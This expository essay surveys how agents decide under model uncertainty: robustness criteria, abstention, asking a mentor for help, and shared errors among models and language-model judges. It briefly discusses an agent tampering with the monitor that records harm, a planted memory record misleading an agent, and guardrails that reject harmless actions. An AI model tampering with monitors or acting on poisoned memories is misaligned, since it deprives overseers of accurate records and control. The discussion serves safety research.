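Suppose an unknown number lies between 0 and 1,000, and the best estimate is 100. Plan P fails only if the number is between 101 and 102. Plan Q works only if it is between 90 and 110. The radius is 1 for P and 10 for Q. However, P works over 99.9 per cent of the range and Q over only 2 per cent. Q is the safer plan if the estimate is known to be accurate to within 5, but if the estimate is little better than a guess, ranking the plans by radius is a bad mistake.

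A radius also requires a way to measure distance. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 3-2022*, gives the example of a climate problem whose three unknowns are a temperature, a concentration and an area. Measuring distance here requires deciding how many degrees are as large an error as one square kilometre, and that decision can determine which plan has the larger radius. The same difficulty arises for any agent whose world model contains several kinds of quantity.

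Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, rejects the objection on the grounds that every theory of robustness starts from the models an analyst has. Info-gap theory does not assume that these models are right, and the set of errors it considers usually expands without limit. The greater the robustness, the wider the range around the models over which confidence is warranted.

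This reply is correct about large radii. If a plan works for every number from 0 to 900, it hardly matters that the analyst started at 100. But whether a radius is large depends on how big the errors might be, and the theory is meant for cases where nobody knows this. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must judge it. The reply does not help when all the radii are small, as with P and Q, because a small radius does not show what happens beyond the first failure. Hayes and colleagues, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), reasonably want users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their situation.

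The dispute is also about whether the theory is new. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, classifies it as a special case of Wald's maximin. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) finds that under mild conditions the info-gap solution is also a worst-case solution for a suitable size of error. For the delivery company, choosing by worst-case value also leads to the drones if the wind can exceed the forecast by at most 0.83 units. The practical difference is whether the company starts with a limit on the error or with a required result.

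Sniedovich's objection applies equally to stability of choice. Fishburn and colleagues' smallest change of probabilities and the farmer's 14 per cent tolerance are also distances from an estimate to the first failure.

### Which criterion answers which question?

To find out whether better data could change the plan, an analyst should measure how much the model must change before a different action becomes the best choice. To decide whether that change matters, the analyst needs the regret. The largest regret of the chosen action is also an upper limit on what the agent could gain by finding out which model is right before it acts. At the coast that limit is 0.1, so even a short delay may lose more than the agent would gain.

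The worst-case value is what the agent can count on, provided that M covers the truth and excludes absurd possibilities. If the agent has trustworthy probabilities, the average value makes better use of them. Info-gap robustness suits an agent with a firm requirement and a reasonable estimate, but no clear limit on the estimate's error.

To prevent serious harm, the agent can apply these measures to the harm H instead of its own score U. It then finds either the greatest harm in any model or the largest error at which the harm stays within the limit h. For the agent short of disk space, deleting files without a backup can remain the best action however much new data arrives. But if the agent expects a light week, an ordinary week is enough to push the loss past the limit of 10 files.

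## Under what conditions does stability guarantee safety?

A stable decision can still do harm, as when the agent deletes irreplaceable files. But under four conditions, a stable action is never worse than doing nothing.

### Four premises

Let m* be the true world, and write 0 for the action of doing nothing. Suppose that:

1. The perturbation set M contains m*. This is coverage.
2. The agent has checked every model in M and found action a optimal in all of them.
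3. The objective U counts every harm and weighs it correctly against the benefits.
4. Doing nothing is one of the actions that the agent compares.

Then a is at least as good as doing nothing. Since a is optimal in every model in M, and m* is in M, a is optimal in m*. Doing nothing is one of the alternatives, so

U(a, m*) ≥ U(0, m*).

Because U weighs harms and benefits correctly, a higher score means a better result.

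For example, a farm's agent can spray a crop from a drone, spray it from a plane, or not spray it. In strong wind, the spray drifts onto a neighbour's beehives, and spray from the plane does the most damage.

| Wind | Drone | Plane | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Light | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | −15 | −30 | 0 |

If M contains all three winds, the best action depends on the model, so the agent abstains. If the wind can only be calm or light and M contains just those two, the drone passes the check and does more good than harm.

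Suppose the wind is strong and one premise fails. If coverage fails, M contains only calm and light wind, so the drone passes and the flight does 15 points more harm than good. The same happens if M includes strong wind but the agent tests only a few low wind speeds. If the objective leaves out the bees, the drone might score 2 in strong wind and the plane −1, which makes the drone best in all three models. If the agent compares the drone only with the plane, the drone is again best in all three, because −15 is better than −30.

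Stability still gives a weaker guarantee when coverage is approximate or uncertain. If some model in M gives the value of every action to within e, then a is at most 2e worse than doing nothing, by the same argument as for action gaps. If M contains the true world with probability 95 per cent, the agent has at most a 5 per cent chance of taking an action that is worse than doing nothing, but this does not limit how bad that action might be.

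The conclusion also doesn't limit harm in absolute terms. Suppose U is benefit minus harm, and doing nothing brings neither. A stable action's harm then can't exceed its benefit, but an action with a benefit of 1,000 may do 999 points of harm. To enforce a bound on harm this way, the designer would have to subtract a penalty larger than any possible benefit whenever an action breaks the bound. Such an action would then score below doing nothing and could not be optimal, as long as doing nothing stays within the bound. If doing nothing is itself disastrous, as with a patient who is bleeding, an action can be no worse than doing nothing and still be disastrous.

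In one respect, the stability check is stricter than the theorem needs. The proof compares a only with doing nothing, so any action that beats doing nothing in every model has the same guarantee, even if the best action differs between models. The driver choosing between the coast road and the hill road could take either if both are better than staying at home in both models. The stability check makes the agent abstain in this case because no single action is best in every model, but abstaining is no safer in the theorem's sense.

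### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

The first two premises are hard to meet because somebody has to choose M. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a simpler problem in which the data determine M. A program must learn a yes-or-no rule, such as which mushrooms are poisonous, from labelled examples. It starts with a class of hypotheses and discards every one that gets an example wrong. The remaining hypotheses play the role of M.

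The consistent selective strategy starts with a class of rules and keeps those that get every training example right. It answers a new case only if all the remaining rules give the same answer, and otherwise abstains. If the true rule was in the original class, it is among the remaining rules, so any answer they all give is correct.

The drawback of answering only when all survivors agree is the number of cases the strategy declines. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of cases it answers "coverage", but "answer rate" avoids confusion with coverage of the true world. They prove that no strategy guaranteed never to err can have a higher answer rate. A strategy that answers a case on which two survivors disagree must contradict at least one of them, and the data can't rule out that this survivor is the truth.

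With K hypotheses and N examples, the answer rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N.

For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an answer rate of 30 per cent after 1,000 examples and 93 per cent after 10,000. An ordinary learner, which always answers, needs far less data to do well. The standard bound on its error rate uses the logarithm of K instead of K, so after 1,000 examples it is wrong in at most about 1 per cent of cases, again with probability 95 per cent. Most of the data is therefore needed to rule out errors entirely.

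A class like the one El-Yaniv and Wiener use to show that the bound is nearly tight shows why. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 kinds of mushroom is poisonous, and each hypothesis names a different one. After the program has seen 400 harmless kinds, 600 hypotheses remain. Each unseen kind is poisonous under one of them and harmless under the other 599, so the program abstains on all 600 kinds. A learner that called them all harmless would be wrong about one.

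With infinitely many hypotheses, the answer rate can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the true rule is a straight line between two arcs that bulge towards each other, and every case lies on one of the arcs. The surviving hypotheses agree only inside the polygons whose corners are the examples. Because the arcs are curved, every new case lies outside these polygons, however many examples the program has seen. When the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, however, the answer rate for straight-line rules approaches 100 per cent as examples accumulate.

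For straight-line rules, the program can also check whether an infinite set of survivors agrees on a new case, without listing them. It adds the case to the examples, first labeled "yes" and then "no", and tests each time whether some line still separates the two groups. If one does both times, the survivors disagree on the case.

### When the truth is not in the class

The guarantee against errors no longer holds if the true rule is not in the class. El-Yaniv and Wiener's follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, describes a program that instead keeps every hypothesis whose error on the examples is close to the lowest, and answers only where all of these agree. With high probability, the best hypothesis in the class is among them, so whenever the program answers, it gives the same answer as that hypothesis. If the best hypothesis is wrong in 10 per cent of the cases the program answers,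 the program is wrong in those cases too.

Agreement can still be a useful signal. Since finding every near-best hypothesis is computationally hard, El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation. For each new case, they measured how much the error on the examples rose when they forced the classifier to give the opposite answer, and declined the cases where it rose least. In effect, this measures how much the model has to change before its decision does. On five of six medical data sets, this method was better at choosing which cases to decline than the usual one, which declines those closest to the boundary between the two answers. On one of them, the error fell steadily to zero as the classifier declined more cases, while the usual method never got below 8 per cent.

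In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) write that even the strongest guarantees give practitioners limited guidance, because real models are often misspecified and data are finite. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but always declines the cases it would get wrong before any others. If both are right in 80 per cent of cases, the ideal one could answer 80 per cent of them without a mistake. They attribute the gap between real classifiers and the ideal to five sources: unpredictable cases, a model too limited to represent the truth, a poor ranking of cases by confidence, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the data after training. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to improve the ranking. If every score of 0.9 becomes 0.8, the scores may be more accurate, but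 the classifier still declines the same cases first.

### Safe in every model

A harm check requires an action to stay within the harm bound in every model. It needs only the first two kinds of premise, coverage and a complete check. The measure of harm must be right, but the objective no longer has to be, and the options no longer have to include doing nothing. The agent does need a safe fallback for when no action passes.

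*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that act on stored memories. Its example is an agent that has to delete temporary files and then email a completion note. The agent's memory lists a certain folder as disposable and a certain address as approved, but both records may be out of date, and somebody may have planted the one about the address.

The system first lists the plausible worlds: both records are right, the folder now holds shared results, or the address is wrong. It removes any world that contradicts hard evidence, then scores each of the others on how badly it fits, based on the age and origin of the records and on conflicts with other information. It keeps those that score below a threshold.

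Conformal prediction sets the threshold using past cases in which the true world is known. Akewar and Ranjan used 2,000 such cases in their experiments and aimed to exclude the true world at most 5 per cent of the time, so they set the threshold at the 1,901st smallest of the true worlds' scores. If new cases resemble the old ones, at least 95 per cent of true worlds will pass.

Next, the system looks for an action that is safe in every remaining world. Such an action has a certificate, and the agent may take it. The system treats worlds as one if the same actions are safe in each, so it can ignore details that don't affect safety. In the example, neither action has a certificate, because deleting is unsafe if the folder holds shared results and sending is unsafe if the address is wrong.

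The system then chooses a probe, a check that uses few resources and has little or no side effect. It favors probes that are likely to rule out the worlds blocking a certificate, relative to the resources they use. Checking who owns the folder could allow the deletion, and looking up the address could allow the email. A general question such as "are you sure?" might settle neither. If no probe justifies the resources it would use, or the budget runs out, the agent waits, passes the decision to a person or gives up.

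A certified action can be unsafe only if the true world is missing from the set. This can happen in two ways. Let β be the chance that the system never proposes the true world at all. If it does propose it, the threshold excludes it with probability at most α. The chance of an unsafe action is therefore at most

β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with three to six worlds and three actions per episode. The table shows the results with α = 5 per cent and β = 0.

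| Method | Unsafe action | Task completed | Fallback | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Fall back if the best scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Certificate, no probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| Certificate, up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

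A single random check reduces unsafe actions from 41.2 to 4.8 per cent, which is most of the improvement. Adding the certificate and choosing probes better roughly halves the remaining unsafe actions. Without probes, the certificate is about as safe, but the agent stops and falls back in more than half of the episodes. Allowing one probe cuts this fallback rate to 2.4 per cent.

The percentages of unsafe actions are shares of all episodes, including those in which the agent does not act. Without probes, the agent acts in 47.2 per cent of episodes, so 5.3 per cent of its actions are unsafe, slightly more than the 5 per cent target. An agent that acted in a tenth of episodes could stay within the target even if half of its actions were unsafe.

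In a further experiment, Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of the proposals in about 10 per cent of episodes. The agent then took an unsafe action in 10.1 per cent of episodes and never fell back. Leaving out the true world can remove the only proposed world in which a wrong action looks wrong, so the stability check certifies the action instead of flagging it. Better calibration can't fix this, and neither can probes that only distinguish between the proposed worlds. In practice, β may be large if one mistaken belief shapes all the proposals.

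The simulator also makes the problem easier, because its safety labels are exact, its probes always return the right answer and the true world is one of a handful. Akewar and Ranjan describe the results as a check of the mechanism, not as evidence about deployed agents. A real system would have to build the worlds from messy text and correctly judge the safety of each action in each world. The threshold would have to be reset whenever the tools, tasks or attackers change.

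### When harm is a matter of probability

In a given world, many actions have some probability of causing harm rather than being definitely safe or unsafe. Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate of that probability among plausible theories. They rank theories by their probability given the data, and count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

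Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and c is 0.05. The first three stay, but the fourth is dropped because it has 1 per cent of the combined total. If the theories put the chance of harm from some action at 0, 1, 40 and 90 per cent, the cautious estimate is 40 per cent. Averaging over all four theories gives only 4.8 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set and the cautious estimate is never below the true chance of harm. This holds even when the agent's actions influence the data. When the observations are independent and come from the same source, the agent eventually needs only the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. But the result doesn't show how much data the agent needs before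 it can rely on that theory alone.

They tried these guardrails on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average payoffs. A payoff above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. The 1,024 theories started with equal probabilities, so keeping the true one with 95 per cent certainty requires c to be below about 1 in 20,000. As c approached zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented nearly all explosions but left the agent with little reward. With c close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

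Limiting the risk of each action doesn't guarantee safety over many actions, even when each action's risk is known exactly. A guardrail that used the true theory and allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion still let many episodes end in one. Over 25 actions, a 10 per cent risk each time gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. SafeCommit's α has the same weakness, because it limits the risk of a single decision, not of a whole mission.

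If the true theory started with zero probability, the bounds don't apply. Independent data then eventually favour the theories whose predictions of the agent's observations are closest to the truth, but such a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a rare accident.

A related difficulty is that the data may not distinguish harm from recorded harm. One theory might describe when harm occurs and another when the monitoring system records it. While the monitor works, both fit equally well, however much data the agent collects. If the monitor fails, the data start to favour the wrong theory. A sufficiently cautious agent would keep both theories in the set it considers. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the agent would have a reason not to tamper with it.

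A cautious agent may reject harmless actions, and more data may not fix this. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large data set and still class harmless actions as harmful. Limiting how much this hampers the agent is an open problem, and they suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to help.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

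*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already used the same rule for plausibility in an agent that learns by imitating a person and can ask that person to take over. The agent considers many models of what the person would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the person to take over.

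Suppose one model predicts that the person would choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The agent chooses each option with the lower of its two predicted probabilities, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. It would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and would always ask if one was certain of A and the other of B. This is a gradual version of the stability check, with a person as the fallback.

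Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks the person in charge less and less often, and that events that are very unlikely when the person is in charge stay unlikely when the agent is. The second result matters for safety because nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand. The theorems don't require the environment to restart, so they cover agents that can't undo their mistakes.

The guarantees are very loose, however. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and the chance of keeping that model in the set is 99 per cent. The theorem would still allow the agent to ask on about 5 × 10¹⁹ consecutive steps, which would take more than a million years at a million steps per second.

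Results were much better in a small simulation, where an agent recommended restaurants to three demanding clients using about half a million models of the person who normally made the recommendations. The agent asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But one of the models was exactly right, and Cohen and colleagues concede that including an exact model of a real person is often infeasible.

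Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a different trigger in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which a mentor has recommended the action it is about to take. They assume that if an action is right in one situation, the loss of safety from taking it in another grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two.

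This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues divide situations into many small regions and let the right action in each be independent of the others. An agent that asks the mentor for advice in only a vanishing share of steps never gets advice about most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but over a long time catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

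If the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps spent asking fall to zero over time. The agent no longer needs a correct model of the world, but its class of rules must include the mentor's, so a coverage requirement remains. The extra risk can also fall extremely slowly. According to the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps if one number describes the situation, and 10²¹ times as many if ten numbers do.

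*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. To show why such an agent needs help, the paper describes a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to heaven forever and the other to hell. Without help, the agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

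If nobody is available to ask, the agent can still do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that gets zero for abstaining and can lose any amount by acting. It acts in situations close to those it trained on, cautiously explores slightly less familiar ones, and abstains in the rest. If situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and similar ones have similar results, its average regret falls to zero. But if every situation is far from those it trained on, it has no safe way to learn which actions would be worthwhile.

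All these agents must be able to tell when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports a test of this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin that, in training, is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the end. A rule for asking for help based on an ensemble of models did no better than asking at random. One of the two best rules was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. This rule would be much less useful in a task where pursuing the wrong goal does immediate harm.

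## Does agreement among models show that they are right?

If a perturbation set is sure to cover the true world, agreement on an action proves that the action is best. Usually nobody can be sure of this, so agreement is only evidence, and it is weaker if the models would make the same mistakes.

### Copies of one mistake

Suppose an agent runs a reservoir and has to decide in April whether to keep it full or release some water. Its world model predicts the inflow from rainfall but leaves out melting snow. To check the decision, the agent makes 1,000 copies of the model and, in each, randomly changes the rainfall forecast, how fast the soil absorbs water and the capacity of the spillway. Keeping the reservoir full is best in all 1,000 copies.

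The operators have learned that the decision doesn't depend on those three numbers. They have learned nothing about the effect of snow, because none of the copies includes it, and even a million such copies would agree. An agent that kept the reservoir full whatever its model predicted would also pass the test.

Often models share only part of their errors. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average error is

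σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The n models are therefore worth as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same street tend to give similar answers. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, the same twenty are worth 6.9.

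Even this can be too generous, because correlation measures how errors vary together around their averages and so misses a bias that is the same in every case. If every model always underestimates the inflow by 10 per cent, their average does too.

### When agreement is suspicious

Agreement can even be a reason to suspect a shared flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every model in a set leaves out the same important factor. Suppose also that flawed sets always agree, because the factor that could have divided them is missing, and that sound sets agree 60 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 then involve flawed sets, and all of those end in agreement. Of the other 900, 540 end in agreement. Flawed sets therefore produce 100 of the 640 agreements, so seeing agreement raises the probability of a flaw from 10 to about 16 per cent.

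The same agreement can still be evidence that the action is right. Suppose that sound sets are always right when they agree, and that the agent's action is right half the time in all other cases. Before the check, the action is right in 770 of the 1,000 decisions, or 77 per cent. Among the 640 that end in agreement, it is right in 590, or 92 per cent. The other 50 are mistakes caused by shared flaws, which more copies of the same model won't reveal.

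Agreement is more suspicious if sound sets of models seldom agree. If they agreed only 10 per cent of the time, agreement would raise the probability of a flaw to 53 per cent. An engineer therefore has reason to worry when a set of models all agree on a question that normally divides good models.

### Independent lies

Biologists have a similar problem, because they know that all their models are false in some respect. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models lead to similar results, the result depends relatively little on the details of any one model.

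One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. The first model has two distinct habitats, and the second has a continuous range of them. Both models support the claim, but both ignore genes and look only for the best possible population. Levins therefore added a third model with a single gene in two variants, and it supported the claim too. The third model is valuable because it drops an assumption that the other two share.

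Levins also gave an example of agreement that should not convince anyone. According to a standard equation for the growth of one species, faster-breeding species have smaller populations on average. A quite different system of equations, for many predators and their prey, gives the same result. But both do so for the same reason. The number r that stands for the breeding rate also makes the population crash faster when it exceeds what the environment can support, which r was never meant to describe. The result can reverse if we add outside predators that kill a fixed share p of the population. The single-species equation becomes

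dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px,

where x is the size of the population and K is the most the environment can support. The population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. For K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness lacks a proper definition. They also objected that the method is a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true, but this again depends on coverage. If all of them are false, comparing them with each other adds no observation of the world.

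In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had turned a description of how scientists work into formal logic. Levins still held that an inference becomes more reliable when several models support it, but admitted giving no argument for this in 1966 because it had seemed obvious. This reply leaves the objection largely unanswered, because Levins's own example of the breeding rate shows that the claim isn't true of every group of models.

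Michael Weisberg's reply in *Robustness Analysis* is more useful because it specifies what the agreement supports. He argues that it supports a conditional claim that the result will follow if the mechanism the models share is at work and nothing interferes. In the reservoir example, agreement among the 1,000 copies supports the claim that the agent should keep the reservoir full if the water comes only from rain. It doesn't show that the water comes only from rain, so someone has to check the mountains for another source.

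Schupbach also starts from Levins's question of whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on its simplifications. Schupbach argues that a further model adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. In the reservoir case, the rival explanation is that the models agree because they all omit snow. Another copy with different soil can't rule this out, because it would agree whether or not snow matters. A model that includes snow would probably disagree if snow mattered, so its agreement would support the result.

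Philosophers still dispute what "independent" should mean for models. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni suggested that two simplifying assumptions are independent if, given that the result is true, the chance of deriving it with one does not depend on the chance of deriving it with the other. Margherita Harris argued in 2021 that this is implausible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes that models shown to be robust violate the condition and that their agreement isn't enough to conclude that the result is true. It still defends checking for such agreement as beneficial.

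### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate science is the best-known case in which people act on the agreement of models that nobody believes are exactly right. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement would mean that a prediction is likely to be true, justify greater confidence in it or make the evidence for it more secure. Parker found that none of the arguments for these conclusions worked when the climate models of the time agreed on an interesting prediction about future climate change.

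One obstacle is that the models are related. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman analysed a new generation of climate models in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) and concluded that the models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation. Most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. Counting the models that agree would therefore mean counting some pieces of code several times.

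This criticism applies to counting how many models agree, not to other evidence for the models. Knutti and colleagues also found that the new generation of models matched observations better than older ones, and that the poorest models had disappeared. Dethier argues that the problem lies in agreement rather than in the models, so there should be more informative ways to use them. For example, if ten models all predict warmer summers, the fact that they agree leaves out how much warming each one predicts and how well each reproduces the past climate.

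### Language models that fail together

A designer could build a perturbation set by asking one language model many times what an action would lead to, or by asking several different models. Researchers have used questions with known answers to measure how often such responses share mistakes.

Asking the same model again adds very little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 74 per cent if the answers had been equally scattered but centred on the truth. Making the model's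 answers more random changed the error of the average by about 1 per cent at most.

The random part of each answer was independent, and averaging removed it. But this part was small compared with the model's typical error on the question, which all its answers shared.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice science questions. The study used 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On 77 per cent of the questions, at least 80 per cent of the answers were the same. The majority answer was right in 52 per cent of these cases, compared with 48 per cent overall, so strong agreement was barely evidence that an answer was right. A smaller model in the same family reached this level of agreement less often, but when it did, the majority answer was right 64 per cent of the time.

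Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about 2 million and underestimated larger ones.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if wrong answers were random. Among 71 models on another, it happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent. The random baseline is rather low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But two models from different companies,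 with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time. Models shared more errors when they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply by being right. Their measure is

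(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and their errors are independent, both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both will pick the same wrong option 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 65 per cent. If the models actually agree on 85 per cent of the questions, they exceed chance by 0.20 out of a possible 0.35, so the measure is about 0.57. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. They found that mistakes were more similar among more accurate models.

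Newer studies have tested panels of models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the panel overall. Unanimity was therefore evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent judges of the same quality, whose unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

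In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

| Source of answers | Number | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent answers |
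|---|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

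The correlations depend on the questions, so the rows from different studies are not strictly comparable. They also don't show why the models fail together. Hard questions seem to be only a small part of the reason. Kohli estimated that shared difficulty accounted for 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty on the same task, the correlation between the leading models barely changed. Fortuna and Bertalanič list several possible causes: similar training text, the way people construct the questions, and mistakes in the answer key.

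*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models that forecast the outcomes of 568 events. This figure deserves less weight because part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If two excellent forecasters both give such an event a 60 per cent chance and it happens, both have an error of 40 points in the same direction.

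Exchanging estimates makes models agree without correcting the errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave models each other's estimates and had them revise their own. Three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93 per cent but did not change the error that the answers had in common.

### Pairwise correlation is not enough

A stability check requires every model to agree, so it fails when they all favour the same wrong action. The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often this happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. All three might be wrong together in a quarter of cases, with exactly one wrong in the rest. Or exactly two might be wrong in three quarters of cases and none in the rest, so that all three are never wrong together. The formula counts them as three independent models in both situations.

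*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test in which all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The count is small, and errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

Unanimity can still be a much better filter than a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so an agent that answered only when all 15 agreed would be wrong on at most 1.6 per cent of all questions, though it might decline to answer many.

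### Building a more informative set

Agreement with a second, separately built set of models is much stronger evidence than agreement with extra copies of the first. Suppose another team builds its own set for the reservoir, also with a 10 per cent chance of missing something important. As before, models in a flawed set always agree, and models in sound sets agree in the same 60 per cent of decisions. If the two teams' flaws are independent, both sets are flawed in 10 of 1,000 decisions. At least one is sound in the other 990, and both sets favour the same action in 594 of those. When they agree, the chance that both are flawed is therefore 10/604, or 1.7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the first set alone. But if a flaw in one team's set means a 50 per cent chance of a flaw in the other's, the figure is 8 per cent.

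The teams should therefore differ in whatever could cause a common mistake: the structure of their models, the data they use and the assumptions they learned from each other. Models with different names can still make the same mistakes, as the shared climate code shows. Training the same model again isn't enough either. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, the second added just 0.11 to the number of independent judges. For the reservoir, a model that tracks snow and temperature or the flood records of a similar valley would help more than a fifth language model.

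Difference alone doesn't make a model useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, they both accept a fraction

p² + r·p(1 − p).

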